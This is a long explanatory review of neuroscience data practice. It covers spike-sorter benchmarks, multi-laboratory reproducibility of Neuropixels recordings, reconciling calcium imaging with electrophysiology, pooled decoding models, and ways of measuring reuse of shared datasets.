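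The objection to the simulation seems sound. Garcia and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2020 comparison, now accept that such simulations use models of neurons studied outside the living brain, whose spikes look different. But unrealistic simulated spikes cannot explain why both experts rejected 174 of Kilosort2's units from the real recording. Some of these units may have contained real spikes from several neurons, but the experts didn't consider them usable.

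### Kilosort4's own benchmark

Pachitariu and colleagues then built simulations from the spike shapes of real neurons. Each lasted 45 minutes and had 600 neurons to find, plus 600 fainter background sources. The probe stayed still in one simulation, and in the others it drifted gradually, moved in quick jerks or shifted by 30 microns halfway through. A neuron counted as found if the shares of false and missed spikes added up to less than 0.2. The unit in the earlier example would pass, because 0.053 + 0.1 = 0.153.

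Kilosort4 found 80–90% of the neurons. IronClust, the best sorter outside the Kilosort family, generally found about 50%. Kilosort 2, 2.5 and 3 also did better than IronClust. Without drift, SpyKING CIRCUS and MountainSort4 did about as well as IronClust, but they have no explicit drift correction and fell far behind when the drift was large. After the sudden 30-micron shift, many sorters reported a neuron as two units, one from before the shift and one from after, and so found exactly half its spikes.

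To make the comparison fairer, the developers tried several detection thresholds for each of the strongest rivals and kept the best one. They also counted false units, including only those with few impossibly close spikes, and found 50 to 100 for Kilosort4, similar to the other sorters. This count is more lenient than the one Buccino and colleagues used, but many laboratories choose their units this way. Still, Kilosort4's own developers designed the test, and they simulated the type of drift that their program corrects.

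### 4,800 inserted neurons

The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics ran a larger test on its own recordings before making Kilosort4 its default. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (2026) describes how the team made hybrid recordings by inserting ten artificial neurons into each of 36 recordings from first-generation Neuropixels probes and 60 from Neuropixels 2.0. They did this five times with different neurons, which gave 1,800 known neurons for the older probe and 3,000 for the newer one. Adding all 50 neurons to a recording at once would have been quicker but might have changed its character.

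Each inserted neuron fired at random, on average 15 times a second, with spikes of 50 to 200 microvolts. The team estimated the brain's movement and shifted the inserted spikes to match. They then sorted every recording with both versions of Kilosort and did not correct the output.

Kilosort4 did better overall than version 2.5 on both probes. Its accuracy was 0.28 standard deviations higher on the older probe and 0.41 higher on the newer one, and its recall was 0.32 and 0.42 higher. The gains were largest for faint neurons. Kilosort4 had a unit that at least loosely matched an inserted neuron (an accuracy of 0.2 or more) in 3,652 cases (76%), compared with 3,046 (63%) for version 2.5.

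Precision also rose overall, by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations. But for neurons that both versions found, Kilosort4's precision was slightly lower than version 2.5's, because it recovered more of each neuron's spikes but also picked up a few more false ones. Overall precision probably rose because it also includes neurons that version 2.5 missed or sorted badly.

The 76% is lower than the 80–90% in Kilosort4's own benchmark, even though that benchmark required a much closer match. The tests differ in too many ways to say exactly why, including spike size and the choice of recordings. A laboratory should not assume that Kilosort4 will find 80–90% of the neurons near its own probes.

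Kilosort4 took almost twice as long to run as version 2.5. The institute estimates that its pipeline, from raw voltages to an NWB file, costs $5.55 per hour of recording from one 384-channel probe, at Amazon's April 2025 prices. Sorting with Kilosort4 accounts for $3.24 of this. (The costs it lists for the separate steps add up to $5.46.) A two-hour session with six probes costs about $66. It takes 18 hours because the system processes the probes in parallel, whereas a single rented machine would take about 75 hours and cost more than $90. Parallel processing would save little time for laboratories that use only one or two probes.

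Parallel computing also made the test practical. Comparing the two versions on the older probes took 14 hours instead of an estimated 36 days on one workstation. The institute reused the setup to test compression that discards some detail, which roughly halves the size of files already compressed without loss. This compression made no significant difference to sorting for the older probes and made it slightly worse for the newer ones. Even with the strongest compression, Kilosort4 did better than version 2.5 did on the full data.

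### Templates from neurons that Kilosort had already found

A hybrid test can include only neurons whose templates are already available. If those templates come from one sorter's output, the test will leave out neurons that this sorter tends to miss or split, which gives that sorter an advantage over the others.

Pachitariu and colleagues built their hybrid recordings with templates from Kilosort4's own output and kept only clean units, so the test contained only neurons that Kilosort4 had already isolated well. The spike shapes in their drift simulations came from recordings that the International Brain Laboratory had sorted with pyKilosort, its rewrite of Kilosort 2.5. Neither test included neurons that only IronClust or MountainSort4 could find. This may have widened Kilosort's lead, but measuring the effect would require repeating the tests with templates from other sorters.

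The Allen Institute also used International Brain Laboratory templates for the older probe, so pyKilosort probably produced them. For Neuropixels 2.0, it used templates from a denser probe called Neuropixels Ultra. The paper doesn't name the sorter used for either set. If pyKilosort did produce the first set, any advantage should have gone to Kilosort 2.5, on which it is based. Kilosort4 still did better, so its lead over version 2.5 is probably real. The institute tested only sorters from the Kilosort family, so its test doesn't show how Kilosort compares with other sorters.

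The way the institute moved the inserted spikes also probably didn't decide the result, because the two versions correct drift in nearly the same way. The team mentions other limits, including that real neurons don't fire at random and that the templates did not necessarily come from the brain region where the team inserted them.

### When neighbouring neurons drift differently

Kilosort4 estimates how far the tissue has moved at different depths and shifts all the signals at each depth by the same amount. Banaie Boroujeni, Womelsdorf and Kastner (2026), in *KIASORT*, argue that this isn't enough, because a movement can change the spikes of two neighbouring neurons in different ways. In their model of four neurons, the probe moved 50 microns along its length and only half a micron sideways. After they corrected the lengthwise movement perfectly, some spikes still looked different from before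 the probe moved.

Their sorter, KIASORT, tracks each neuron separately. It stores 15 versions of a neuron's template by default, and when a spike is strongest on a new channel, it checks whether the spike belongs to a neuron already found on another channel. The team tested it against Kilosort4 on simulated 64-channel recordings in which some neurons drifted by up to 50 microns while their neighbours stayed still or moved differently. With pronounced drift of this kind, KIASORT's precision was 5–10% higher, and it found 5–15% more high-quality units. The two sorters performed about equally well without drift or when all the neurons moved together.

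Some scores in *KIASORT* are not comparable with those in the other studies because its accuracy formula also counts as correct the spikes from other neurons that the sorter left out of a unit. If the other neurons in the earlier example fired 19,000 spikes and the sorter put 50 of them in the unit, this formula would give (900 + 18,950) ÷ 20,000 = 0.99 instead of 0.857.

On the public simulations from the Kilosort4 paper, KIASORT came slightly behind Kilosort4 and ahead of all other sorters. So each program did best on the simulation its own developers had designed. The choice between the two programs depends on how often neighbouring neurons drift separately in real brains. Banaie Boroujeni and colleagues show examples from mice and monkeys, but these don't establish how common such drift is.

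### Testing one step at a time

All these comparisons score the final output, which doesn't show which step of a sorter went wrong. In their 2026 study, Garcia and colleagues tested the steps separately, using the components they had rewritten within SpikeInterface. They simulated 30-minute recordings from a 384-channel probe and gave each step perfect input, so that errors from the previous step could not affect its results.

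Methods for the clustering step, which groups spikes into units, were given the exact time of every true spike. The best one still found only 420 of 500 neurons when the probe was stationary. It failed mostly on neurons with faint spikes, and firing rate mattered much less. Methods for the matching step, which searches the recording for known templates, were given the correct templates, and several performed about equally well.

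Drift made both steps much worse, even after correction. The programs could estimate the probe's movement accurately, but matching still suffered even when the team supplied the exact movement. The errors came from estimating what a spike would have looked like at a position between two recording sites. Shifting the templates instead of the recording gave about the same accuracy.

The team then combined the best method for each step into a new sorter called Lupin. Its spike detection comes from Kilosort, its clustering from MountainSort and its matching from YASS, which nobody maintains any more. Magland and colleagues had left YASS out of SpikeForest because it performed so badly that they suspected an installation problem.

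Lupin found more neurons than Kilosort4 in the simulations, with fewer false units. The team had chosen Lupin's parts using the same kind of simulation, so some advantage was to be expected. On three real datasets without ground truth, the two sorters found similar numbers of units that automatic quality checks rated as good.

Garcia and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the probe as still as possible, and to turn off drift correction if the estimated movement is less than 10 microns. Turning off drift correction sharply reduced performance in the Kilosort4 paper, but the simulations in that test ranged from no drift to a sudden shift of 30 microns, and the large movements may account for much of the drop.

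## Combining recordings made in different laboratories

Two laboratories can produce valid NWB files and still have measured different things. *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together*, a 2026 essay in The Transmitter, gives an example from recordings made inside cells. A small voltage arises where the fluid in the recording pipette meets the fluid around the cell, and it shifts every measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts unless the experimenter corrects for it. Some laboratories make the correction and others don't, and papers often omit this detail. The same neuron could therefore appear to rest at −75 millivolts in one file and −62 in another, and both files would pass a check against the NWB schema.

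Laboratories also differ in their surgery and equipment, where their probes end up, how they sort spikes and which units they discard. The best evidence of how much these differences matter when recordings are pooled comes from the International Brain Laboratory, which had ten laboratories carry out the same experiment.

### The same experiment in ten laboratories

Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) described the plan in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*. The signals behind a decision are spread across many brain regions, so the members would train mice on one standard task and coordinate their recordings across the brain. In the task, a striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. The mouse receives water for a correct choice.

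*Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (International Brain Laboratory, Banga and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which ten laboratories aimed Neuropixels probes at the same target 121 times. The planned path crossed a visual area of the cortex, two parts of the hippocampus and two parts of the thalamus. All ten laboratories used the same apparatus and followed the same instructions for surgery and training. They sent the brains to one centre in London for imaging, and a common program based on Kilosort 2.5 sorted the spikes. Few collaborations match their methods so closely, so laboratories that choose their own procedures should expect less agreement than these ten achieved.

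### Where the probes went

The experimenters coated the probes with dye and later traced their tracks through the brain. On average, a probe had entered the brain 356 microns from the planned point. Experimenters sometimes moved a probe on purpose to avoid a blood vessel, but these adjustments averaged only 104 microns. Neither body weight nor brain size explained the rest of the error. The team suspects that the skull landmarks surgeons use don't line up reliably with the brain underneath.

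The probes' angle was also off by 7.5 degrees on average, largely because the standard brain atlas is tilted relative to the coordinates surgeons use. At a depth of four millimetres, that error alone would move a probe's tip sideways by about half a millimetre. Surgeons can correct for the tilt now that they know about it. No laboratory was significantly less accurate than the others, but several probes missed the thalamic targets.

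The dye track doesn't give the precise depth of each recording site either. The team refined the depths using the recordings, in which unusually strong rhythms from one part of the hippocampus mark its position along the probe. A reviewer, whose comments appear with *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, pointed out that depths estimated from the dye alone could be wrong by up to a millimetre, and that most laboratories don't yet make this correction. If a file lists only the region where the experimenter meant to record, some of its neurons may well have the wrong label.

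### A third of the recordings discarded

The main analysis used 82 of the 121 recordings. Eighteen were incomplete because of hardware failures or missing brain images. Another 16 failed the consortium's quality criteria, ten of them because of noisy channels. The last five were excluded because the mouse had completed fewer than 400 trials.

The consortium published ten of its criteria under the name RIGOR, with code that other laboratories can run on their own data. For example, a recording needs at least one good neuron for every ten channels in each region and must show no seizure-like activity. A unit's typical spike must exceed 50 microvolts, and there must be strong evidence that fewer than a tenth of its spikes come from other cells.

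Many of the discarded recordings were obvious outliers, so the checks clearly helped. The team did not test whether other criteria would have produced more or less agreement, so it is harder to say how much the checks helped. The same reviewer wanted a comparison with units that experts had selected by hand. The team replied that it had reviewed thousands of neurons by hand while developing the criteria, and that manual selection would have made the comparison between laboratories hard to reproduce. Reproducibility seems a good reason to prefer automatic criteria, even imperfect ones, given how widely the five sorters in Wood and colleagues' study disagreed.

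Processing recordings the same way also made older data comparable. Different sorters find different numbers of units, so the team took raw recordings from the Allen Institute and from an earlier study by Steinmetz and colleagues and re-sorted them with its own program. When it applied the same criteria to all three datasets, the number of good neurons per channel did not differ significantly.

### Which measurements agreed

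The team called a result reproducible if an analyst could not tell from the data which laboratory had produced it. For the measures in the first four rows of the table below, the team found the laboratory whose values differed most from the other laboratories' values. They then randomly reassigned the mice to laboratories 50,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference that large. They used other statistical tests for the last three rows.

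| Measure | Differences between laboratories |
|---|---|
| Number of neurons, firing rate, electrical noise, strength of slow rhythms | None significant in any of the five regions |
| Spike size | Significant in the visual area |
| Share of neurons that responded to a task event | Significant only in the visual area, when the stimulus appeared |
| Strength of those responses | Significant for some events in the thalamus |
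| Average time course of a neuron's response | Significant for 6 of 40 combinations of laboratory and region |
| Profile of a neuron's responses to many variables at once | Not enough to identify the laboratory |
| How well a group of neurons predicted the mouse's choice, the stimulus side, the reward or the wheel speed | None significant |

One of the 25 tests in the first two rows failed. At the team's 1% threshold, 25 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 22% of the time, so the difference in spike size may be a coincidence.

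The differences in task responses are more worrying. In one thalamic region, neurons recorded at one laboratory showed no change in firing on average when the mouse began to move, while those at another showed a large and consistent change. In the visual area, all four mice from one laboratory had an unusually high share of responsive neurons. The team found no explanation in the animals' behaviour, in their wheel movements or in the positions of the neurons. If the two laboratories had published their thalamic recordings separately, their papers would have given readers different ideas of what the region does.

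Measures that used more information about each neuron varied less between laboratories. The team summarised how each neuron's firing related to the stimulus, choice, reward and movements in a list of 32 numbers. A classifier could identify the brain region from these lists with a score of 0.35, where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.14 for the laboratory, no better than chance. Standard tests, by contrast, check whether a neuron responds significantly to a single event. Many neurons lie close to the cut-off, so small differences can considerably change how many pass.

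### A map of the whole brain

The same procedures let the consortium divide up a much larger job. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports recordings from 699 probes that 12 laboratories inserted into 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. Each laboratory uploaded its recordings to a central server for sorting and processing, which produced 621,733 units. Of these, 75,708 passed the criteria for a well-isolated neuron.

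Signals related to the visual stimulus appeared briefly in the visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also reflected the mouse's choice. Activity related to movement and responses to reward were present almost everywhere. Separate laboratories could have recorded as many neurons with their own tasks, but differences between regions might then have been caused by differences between the tasks.

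Some brain areas are covered much less than others. The main analyses required at least 20 good neurons from at least two sessions, so the result for a poorly covered area could depend on one or two mice. The reproducibility study suggests treating such results with caution. Other researchers have begun to use the collection. *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, for instance, analyses 354 of its sessions, from 115 mice.

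### Two instruments, two accounts of the visual cortex

The Allen Institute's two surveys, one using calcium imaging and the other Neuropixels probes, used the same stimuli and similar apparatus in the same visual areas. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared 41,578 imaged neurons with 11,030 units from the probes. They included only cells that were probably excitatory, and counted a neuron as responsive if it responded to at least a quarter of the presentations of its preferred stimulus.

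The imaging and probe surveys agreed on which stimuli neurons preferred. But more neurons responded in the probe survey, in every area and to every type of stimulus, while the responsive neurons in the imaging survey were more selective.

Grouping neurons by their responses to drifting gratings, stationary gratings, natural images and film clips gives different results for the imaging and probe files. In the imaging files, the largest group responds reliably to none of the four, and only about 10% of neurons respond to all of them. In the probe files, the same procedure puts about 40% of neurons in the group that responds to all four and leaves the group that responds to none empty. Someone who used only the imaging files would naturally conclude that standard theories of vision leave out much of what these neurons do, as the institute's own earlier analysis suggested. A researcher who compared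 one visual area from the imaging survey with another from the probe survey could easily mistake this discrepancy for a difference between the areas.

Siegle and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Matching the cortical layers or the amount the mice ran made little difference. To check whether the glowing protein changed the neurons, they made probe recordings in mice that carried it. The neurons in these mice were no less responsive than those in ordinary mice.

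However, the indicator distorts the signal. Four spikes in a burst can produce a flash many times brighter than four spikes spread over two seconds, although a probe would count four in both cases. If a neuron fires bursts to its preferred stimulus and only isolated spikes to others, imaging shows the bursts clearly but misses most of the other spikes, so the neuron looks more selective than it is. To test this, the team passed the spikes from the probes through a mathematical model of the indicator and processed the simulated brightness traces like real ones. They measured the gap between the two surveys' distributions of selectivity on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average gap for drifting gratings fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Random samples of the imaging data differed from each other by about 0.06, so some discrepancy remained.

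The model hardly changed the share of responsive neurons, and the team attributes the difference between the surveys in that share mainly to which cells the probes detect. A microscope shows a labelled neuron even when it is silent, but a spike sorter needs enough spikes to build a template. The team estimated that the probes had found about 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, in tissue that contains about 90,000 excitatory ones. Sorters also assign some spikes to the wrong unit, which can make an unresponsive neuron seem responsive. The surveys matched better when the team kept only the cleanest units from the probes, or dropped 61% to 93% of the imaged neurons, starting with the least active.

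The choice of processing software also affects results. The team tested two programs that estimate activity from brightness, using neurons whose true spikes were known. Both tracked the firing rate about equally well, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.50, but one reported false activity in 8% of the tenth-of-a-second windows and the other in 21%. For one neuron in the survey, switching programs cut a standard measure of orientation selectivity from 0.91 to 0.45, a change that someone reusing the data would have had no reason to expect from the correlations alone.

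When the team raised the threshold for counting a neuron as responsive from 25% to 40%, only in the probe data, the groups in the two surveys became very similar. They chose 40% because it gave the best match, so the similarity doesn't show that either threshold is correct. Outside the Allen Institute, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, compared matched groups of neurons in behaving mice and also could only partly reconcile the two methods.

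### Training one model on many animals

Some researchers now pool recordings by training a single neural network on all of them. The main difficulty is that neuron 50 in one mouse has no counterpart in another. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (2023) describes one solution, a model called POYO. POYO treats each spike as a token, much as a language model treats a piece of a word. Each token combines the time of the spike with a learned list of numbers that represents the neuron. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, condenses the tokens into a smaller set and uses that set to predict, for example, the animal's movement. Another learned list represents the recording session.

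Each list is specific to a neuron or a session, but the rest of the network is the same for all recordings, so it can learn patterns that recur across animals. For a new mouse, researchers keep the shared part and fit new lists to some of that mouse's data.

*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using the International Brain Laboratory's recordings. It trained models on 423 sessions from 126 mice and tested them on 29 sessions from 13 other mice. In each test session, the models could adapt to the first 60% of the trials and then made predictions for the rest.

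| | POYO, trained on one session | Best of seven models trained on one session | POYO+, first trained on 126 mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licking | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.678 |
| Whisker movement | 0.291 | 0.389 | 0.380 |
| Wheel speed | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.362 |
| Choice of left or right | 63.0% | 64.4% | 68.9% |

In the first three rows, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average. For the choice, guessing would score 50%. Pooling helped only moderately, and an ordinary network trained on one session predicted whisker movement slightly better than the pooled model. POYO+ also learned several tasks at once, so the extra animals may not account for all of its improvement over POYO.

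A model's success at one task was also a poor guide to its success at another. Andre and colleagues tested whether the lists of numbers that POYO+ had learned for individual neurons could be used to predict which of ten broad brain regions each neuron was in. The best score was 0.13 out of 1. A simple description of the intervals between a neuron's spikes reached 0.52, and NuCLR, a model designed to learn the identity of neurons, reached 0.65 without adapting to the new mice.

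Having to adapt a model to each session is a serious limit. Bae and Cha (2026), in *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization*, report that a pretrained model with a separate entry for each neuron did no better than chance on held-out sessions from the same consortium. They propose replacing these entries with descriptions of the whole population's activity between events in the task, which every session shares. Their version predicted movement in the held-out sessions.

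All the mice in *BrainWideBench* did the same task under the same protocol, and Andre and colleagues held out animals rather than laboratories. Their results therefore can't show how well pooling works when laboratories use different methods.

### When method and biology vary together

The 2026 essay in The Transmitter, written by a former director of an international body for neuroscience data standards, argues that pooled training often fails in that situation. For example, suppose laboratory A records only young mice, whose neurons fire five times a second on average, and laboratory B records only old mice, whose neurons fire eight times a second. The difference of three could come from age, from the laboratories' methods, or from both. Recording another thousand mice in each laboratory would measure the difference more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from age. A network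 trained on these data could predict firing rates well and still misestimate the effect of age.

The essay therefore argues that laboratories should standardise their experiments as well as their files, and record the details of method that papers usually omit. It notes that a successful model of the mouse visual cortex, trained on about 135,000 neurons, used data that several laboratories had spent half a decade coordinating. The essay discloses that its author founded a company that developed a data-management platform for this kind of record-keeping.

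Others expect large and varied collections to overcome much of the problem. Eva Dyer and Blake Richards, who both worked on *BrainWideBench*, argued for pooling at scale in an essay for The Transmitter, *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* (2025). If many laboratories record many kinds of animal, a model can be trained on the same biology measured by different methods and learn which differences to ignore. It can also take the recorded details of each experiment as an extra input. In the example, laboratory A would need to record some old mice too. If their neurons fired six times a second, age would account for one of the three extra spikes and method for the other two, assuming the two effects add.

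There is some evidence for this view. Training POYO on recordings from animals in different laboratories, doing different tasks, improved its predictions for new datasets. The 2026 essay describes a study that reconstructed experimental conditions from thousands of published reports. Taking those conditions into account raised the accuracy of classifying newly recorded neurons from 48% to 81%.

Adding more hours of recordings seems to help less. In *iBrain* (2026), increasing the training data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the score on one test of movement prediction only from 0.882 to 0.914, and on another from 0.887 to 0.903. The developers suggest that many of the hours were redundant and that more varied subjects, tasks and equipment would be more useful. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people.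 The model improved predictions on eight tasks, but its developers doubt that a larger version would overcome the variability of the sensors.

The two sides partly agree. Dyer and Richards also want the pooled data to be standardised, and the 2026 essay accepts that a model can separate the effects of method from biological differences if the methods are recorded and the laboratories' experiments overlap. The risk from confounded training data also depends on the model's purpose. A model that controls a prosthetic arm only has to predict one person's movements, and researchers can adapt it to that person. The risk is much greater for someone who wants to learn how brain regions or age groups differ.

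Most laboratories will not adopt another group's whole protocol, but they could collect some overlapping data with much less work. The International Brain Laboratory was able to estimate the differences between its member laboratories because all of them had recorded from the same place in the brain. Laboratories with different research questions could likewise each make a few recordings at a shared brain site, with a shared stimulus, before starting their own experiments.

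## Measuring reuse of shared neuroscience data

Common protocols, file conversion and archives cost money, and anyone deciding whether to pay for them will want to know how much later work uses the shared data. Downloads and citations are easy to count. Papers that report new analyses of the data are better evidence of reuse but take longer to find, and tools that depend on a shared resource are even harder to trace.

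### Downloads and papers

*A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* reports that users had downloaded more than 8 petabytes of data from DANDI by 2025. That is about nine times the 885 terabytes the archive holds. This measure depends heavily on file size. One person who downloads the raw voltages from a single Allen probe session, about 1.2 terabytes, adds as much to the total as a thousand people who each download 1.2 gigabytes. The total includes files that nobody opened and excludes copies downloaded from elsewhere. For example, the Allen Institute keeps its survey files in three places, and DANDI is only one of them.

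Counting papers is a more direct way to measure what people did with the data. De Vries and colleagues found 104 papers and preprints with new analyses of the two Visual Coding surveys by the end of 2022. The papers' first authors came from 50 institutions, so reuse extended beyond a few friendly laboratories. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, and an essay from 2025 still cites this one.

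A count of papers gives the same weight to a study based entirely on the surveys as to one that uses them for a single control. It also leaves out their use in teaching. Several summer schools have used the surveys for student projects, and undergraduates at the University of Washington, Brown University and the University of California, San Diego, have learned to analyse data with them.

Researchers seem to have reused data from CRCNS, the older repository, much less. De Vries and colleagues went through the 111 publications listed on its website and found that researchers had reused 28 of its 150 datasets, four of them more than ten times. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Allen surveys had a software library, tutorials and a summer workshop to support them, while most CRCNS datasets came from single laboratories. The list of publications is also far from complete, as one of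 the repository's own datasets shows.

### Five citations for cai-1

The cai-1 dataset comes from Karel Svoboda's laboratory at Janelia. The experimenters filmed neurons containing a calcium indicator while an electrode on each cell recorded its spikes. The electrode recordings provide ground truth for programs that estimate spikes from the indicator's brightness.

Google Scholar tracked five citations of cai-1, but de Vries and colleagues searched the literature and concluded that probably more than 100 papers had used it. Many of those papers cite the article that introduced the indicators, some name only CRCNS, and others give no source. If the estimate is right, this dataset alone has been used about as many times as the website lists for the whole repository. The figure of 28 reused datasets is therefore a minimum.

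A digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that papers can cite, would help track reuse. The Allen team regrets not building DOIs into its releases, but authors often don't cite them even when they exist. Archives also have different citation rules. Iyer and colleagues report that DANDI asks users to cite a dataset's identifier, while BossDB, an archive for electron microscopy, had no specific requirement.

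The problem extends beyond neuroscience. In *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence*, Cadwallader, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note that Crossref, which registers links between publications, has nearly two billion citation links but labels only a few hundred thousand as citations of datasets. Methods based on citations had suggested that 9–16% of papers reuse data. The team trained a language model to look for reuse in the text of articles and ran it on 4,475 that PLOS published in early 2024. It found reuse in 43% of all the articles and in 37% of the life sciences articles.

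The model tended to miss reuse, particularly in papers that also reported new data, so the true rate by the team's definition is probably higher. But that definition includes researchers who reuse their own old data for a new purpose, so the share of papers that use somebody else's data must be lower, though the study doesn't report by how much.

Citations can also exaggerate reuse. *The Role of Data Papers in Scientific Data Dissemination and Reuse* examined why people cite data papers, which are articles that describe a dataset. Most citations were for description or context, and the citing authors had not analysed the data.

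Archives that control access can keep better records of reuse. NIAGADS, an archive of genetic data on Alzheimer's disease, makes researchers apply for data and report their publications every year. According to *Genomic stewardship in Alzheimer's disease*, NIAGADS staff searched for papers that acknowledged the relevant grants and checked by hand that each had used the data. They found 422, about half from groups outside the consortia that produced the data. An application form would make sense for human genomes even if nobody counted papers, but for mouse recordings it would mainly discourage people from using the data.

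### A contest to infer spikes

The best-documented use of cai-1 is spikefinder, a public contest that ran from November 2016 to May 2017. *Community-based benchmarking improves spike rate inference from two-photon calcium imaging data* (Berens, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. The organisers had 92 recordings of both brightness and true spikes, from 73 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and retina. They published 60 of these in full for training. For the other 32 they published only the brightness, and entrants had to estimate the spikes.

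The organisers added cai-1 to the training data but could not use it for the test, because its answers were already public. The dataset also showed single neurons at high magnification, unlike most experiments.

The score was the correlation between estimated and true spike rates in 40-millisecond steps. The organisers received 37 submissions and analysed ten that beat the best earlier method. The table shows some of these, along with two older methods.

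| Method | Approach | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Detailed model of how spikes change brightness | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Team 2 | Neural network | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Team 4 | Neural network | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Team 6 | Simpler model of how spikes change brightness | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Team 8 | Neural network | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Team 10 | About ten lines of code | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| STM, the best earlier method | Learned from paired recordings | 0.40 | 0.36 |
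| f-oopsi, an older standard | Simple model of how spikes change brightness | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The improvement from 0.36 to 0.44 was substantial, and seven of the ten methods were designed for the contest. Berens and colleagues had hoped to learn which approach was best, but the top six were statistically indistinguishable. The six methods' estimates were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.82, and averaging them raised the score only from 0.438 to 0.444. The methods seem to have extracted much the same information from the films and missed much the same spikes. With time steps of a third of a second, the top score rose to 0.73, so the films showed roughly when a neuron was active much better than exactly when it fired.

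Two of the neural networks had clearly overfitted the training recordings. *Robustness of Spike Deconvolution for Neuronal Calcium Imaging* raised the related objection that trained methods in general may do badly on recordings from laboratories whose data they weren't trained on. The spikefinder contest couldn't test this because its training and test recordings came from the same five collections. Berens and colleagues recommended that a future contest use unfamiliar data.

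Peter Rupprecht, a member of team 5, later worked on this problem with colleagues in Switzerland. They gathered paired recordings from many brain regions and several species and used them to develop CASCADE, a method that worked well on new datasets, according to the Simons Foundation's *Scoring the Brain*. But researchers studying the spinal cord still retrained CASCADE on their own recordings. Their paper, *Spike Rate Inference from Mouse Spinal Cord Calcium Imaging Data*, notes that the two most popular programs for processing calcium films use a different method, OASIS, by default. OASIS needs no paired recordings for training. It was published before the contest ended, and team 6 based its entry on it.

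Researchers kept using the data after the contest ended. *Signal-to-signal neural networks for improved spike estimation from calcium imaging data* used them to test a new method, and *Predicting neuronal firing from calcium imaging using a control theoretic approach* did the same several years later. The second paper describes the data as one of the few public datasets with simultaneous recordings of spikes and brightness. Both papers mention the cai-1 recordings, but anyone who downloads the contest's package could easily cite only the contest.

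### From paired recordings to files on DANDI

Some of the most valuable reuse happens several steps away from the original data. In spike sorting, for example, each step in the sequence below used something from an earlier one.

Laboratories made paired recordings and shared them. SpikeForest's developers reused these recordings, which spared them years of experiments, and people writing new spike sorters no longer had to assemble their own test collection.

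SpikeForest's developers saved a lot of programming by running the sorters through SpikeInterface. The two projects then released a package containing the most common sorters and everything needed to run them. Jeremy Magland, who led SpikeForest, told the Simons Foundation that laboratories used different sorters partly because the programs were so hard to install.

The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics also built its spike-sorting pipeline on SpikeInterface, so its engineers could switch to a newer Kilosort without rewriting the steps before and after sorting.

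The pipeline outputs an NWB file, so the engineers did not have to invent a layout and document it for outsiders, and existing software can open the results. Gillon and colleagues report that the institute tries to capture metadata and convert its data to common standards early, to reduce the work of sharing them later. In January 2026, Cody Baker, one of NeuroConv's developers, created a dataset called "DANDI Compute: AIND Ephys", which DANDI Archive's *Public Dandisets* describes as an experiment in reproducible computing. The name suggests a plan to run the institute's pipeline on recordings already in the archive, but the dataset had no results by May.

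The weakest connection is between the pipeline and SpikeForest's scores. The software carried over from one project to the next without the scores, which were out of date by the time the institute chose its sorter.

Someone who downloads one of the resulting files has no reason to cite the paired recordings at the start of the sequence, and may never have heard of them. Those recordings could therefore be important to thousands of later analyses even if every simple count of their reuse is low. It is difficult to decide how far back to trace such indirect reuse. Kilosort4 also needs PyTorch, for example, but nobody would call PyTorch a neuroscience resource for that reason.

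### What people would have done otherwise

Even a perfect count of reuse would not show how much sharing achieved, because nobody can observe what a laboratory would have done without the public data. The data might have saved the laboratory a month spent making an equally good recording, or they might have made possible a study it would otherwise have given up.

Jordan Farrell, then a postdoc at Stanford, needed simultaneous recordings from several brain regions when the pandemic had closed laboratories. Farrell used public recordings from the Allen Institute and University College London, and added targeted experiments after the laboratories reopened. Without the public data, Farrell would have had to wait or abandon the project.

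Benjamin Dichter argues in *Neuroscience's open-data revolution is just getting started* (The Transmitter, 2025) that researchers should search the archives before planning a new experiment. Using existing data is faster and cheaper, and requires fewer animals. Dichter adds that it makes results more trustworthy, because it is harder to doctor somebody else's data undetected. He also asks grant reviewers to expect applicants to justify new recordings given the data that already exist.

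Dichter founded CatalystNeuro, a consulting company that specialises in open neurophysiology data, and discloses a financial stake in the success of NWB and DANDI. The essay is a piece of advocacy, and its examples are all successes, so they give little indication of how often a search finds useful data. Dichter acknowledges that comparatively few researchers use the archives. Searching first is still good advice because it takes little effort. The proposal for grant reviewers is riskier because it could favour questions that suit the stimuli somebody else chose.

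Reuse also seems to be concentrated on a few datasets, including outside single-neuron recordings. *Psilocybin effects on brain functional connectivity*, a review of brain-scanning studies, lists 20 original datasets and 17 cases in which a later study reanalysed one. One dataset accounts for seven of those cases, and 13 datasets have none. Including the uncounted uses of cai-1 would make CRCNS look more useful overall, but would probably make its reuse look even more concentrated.

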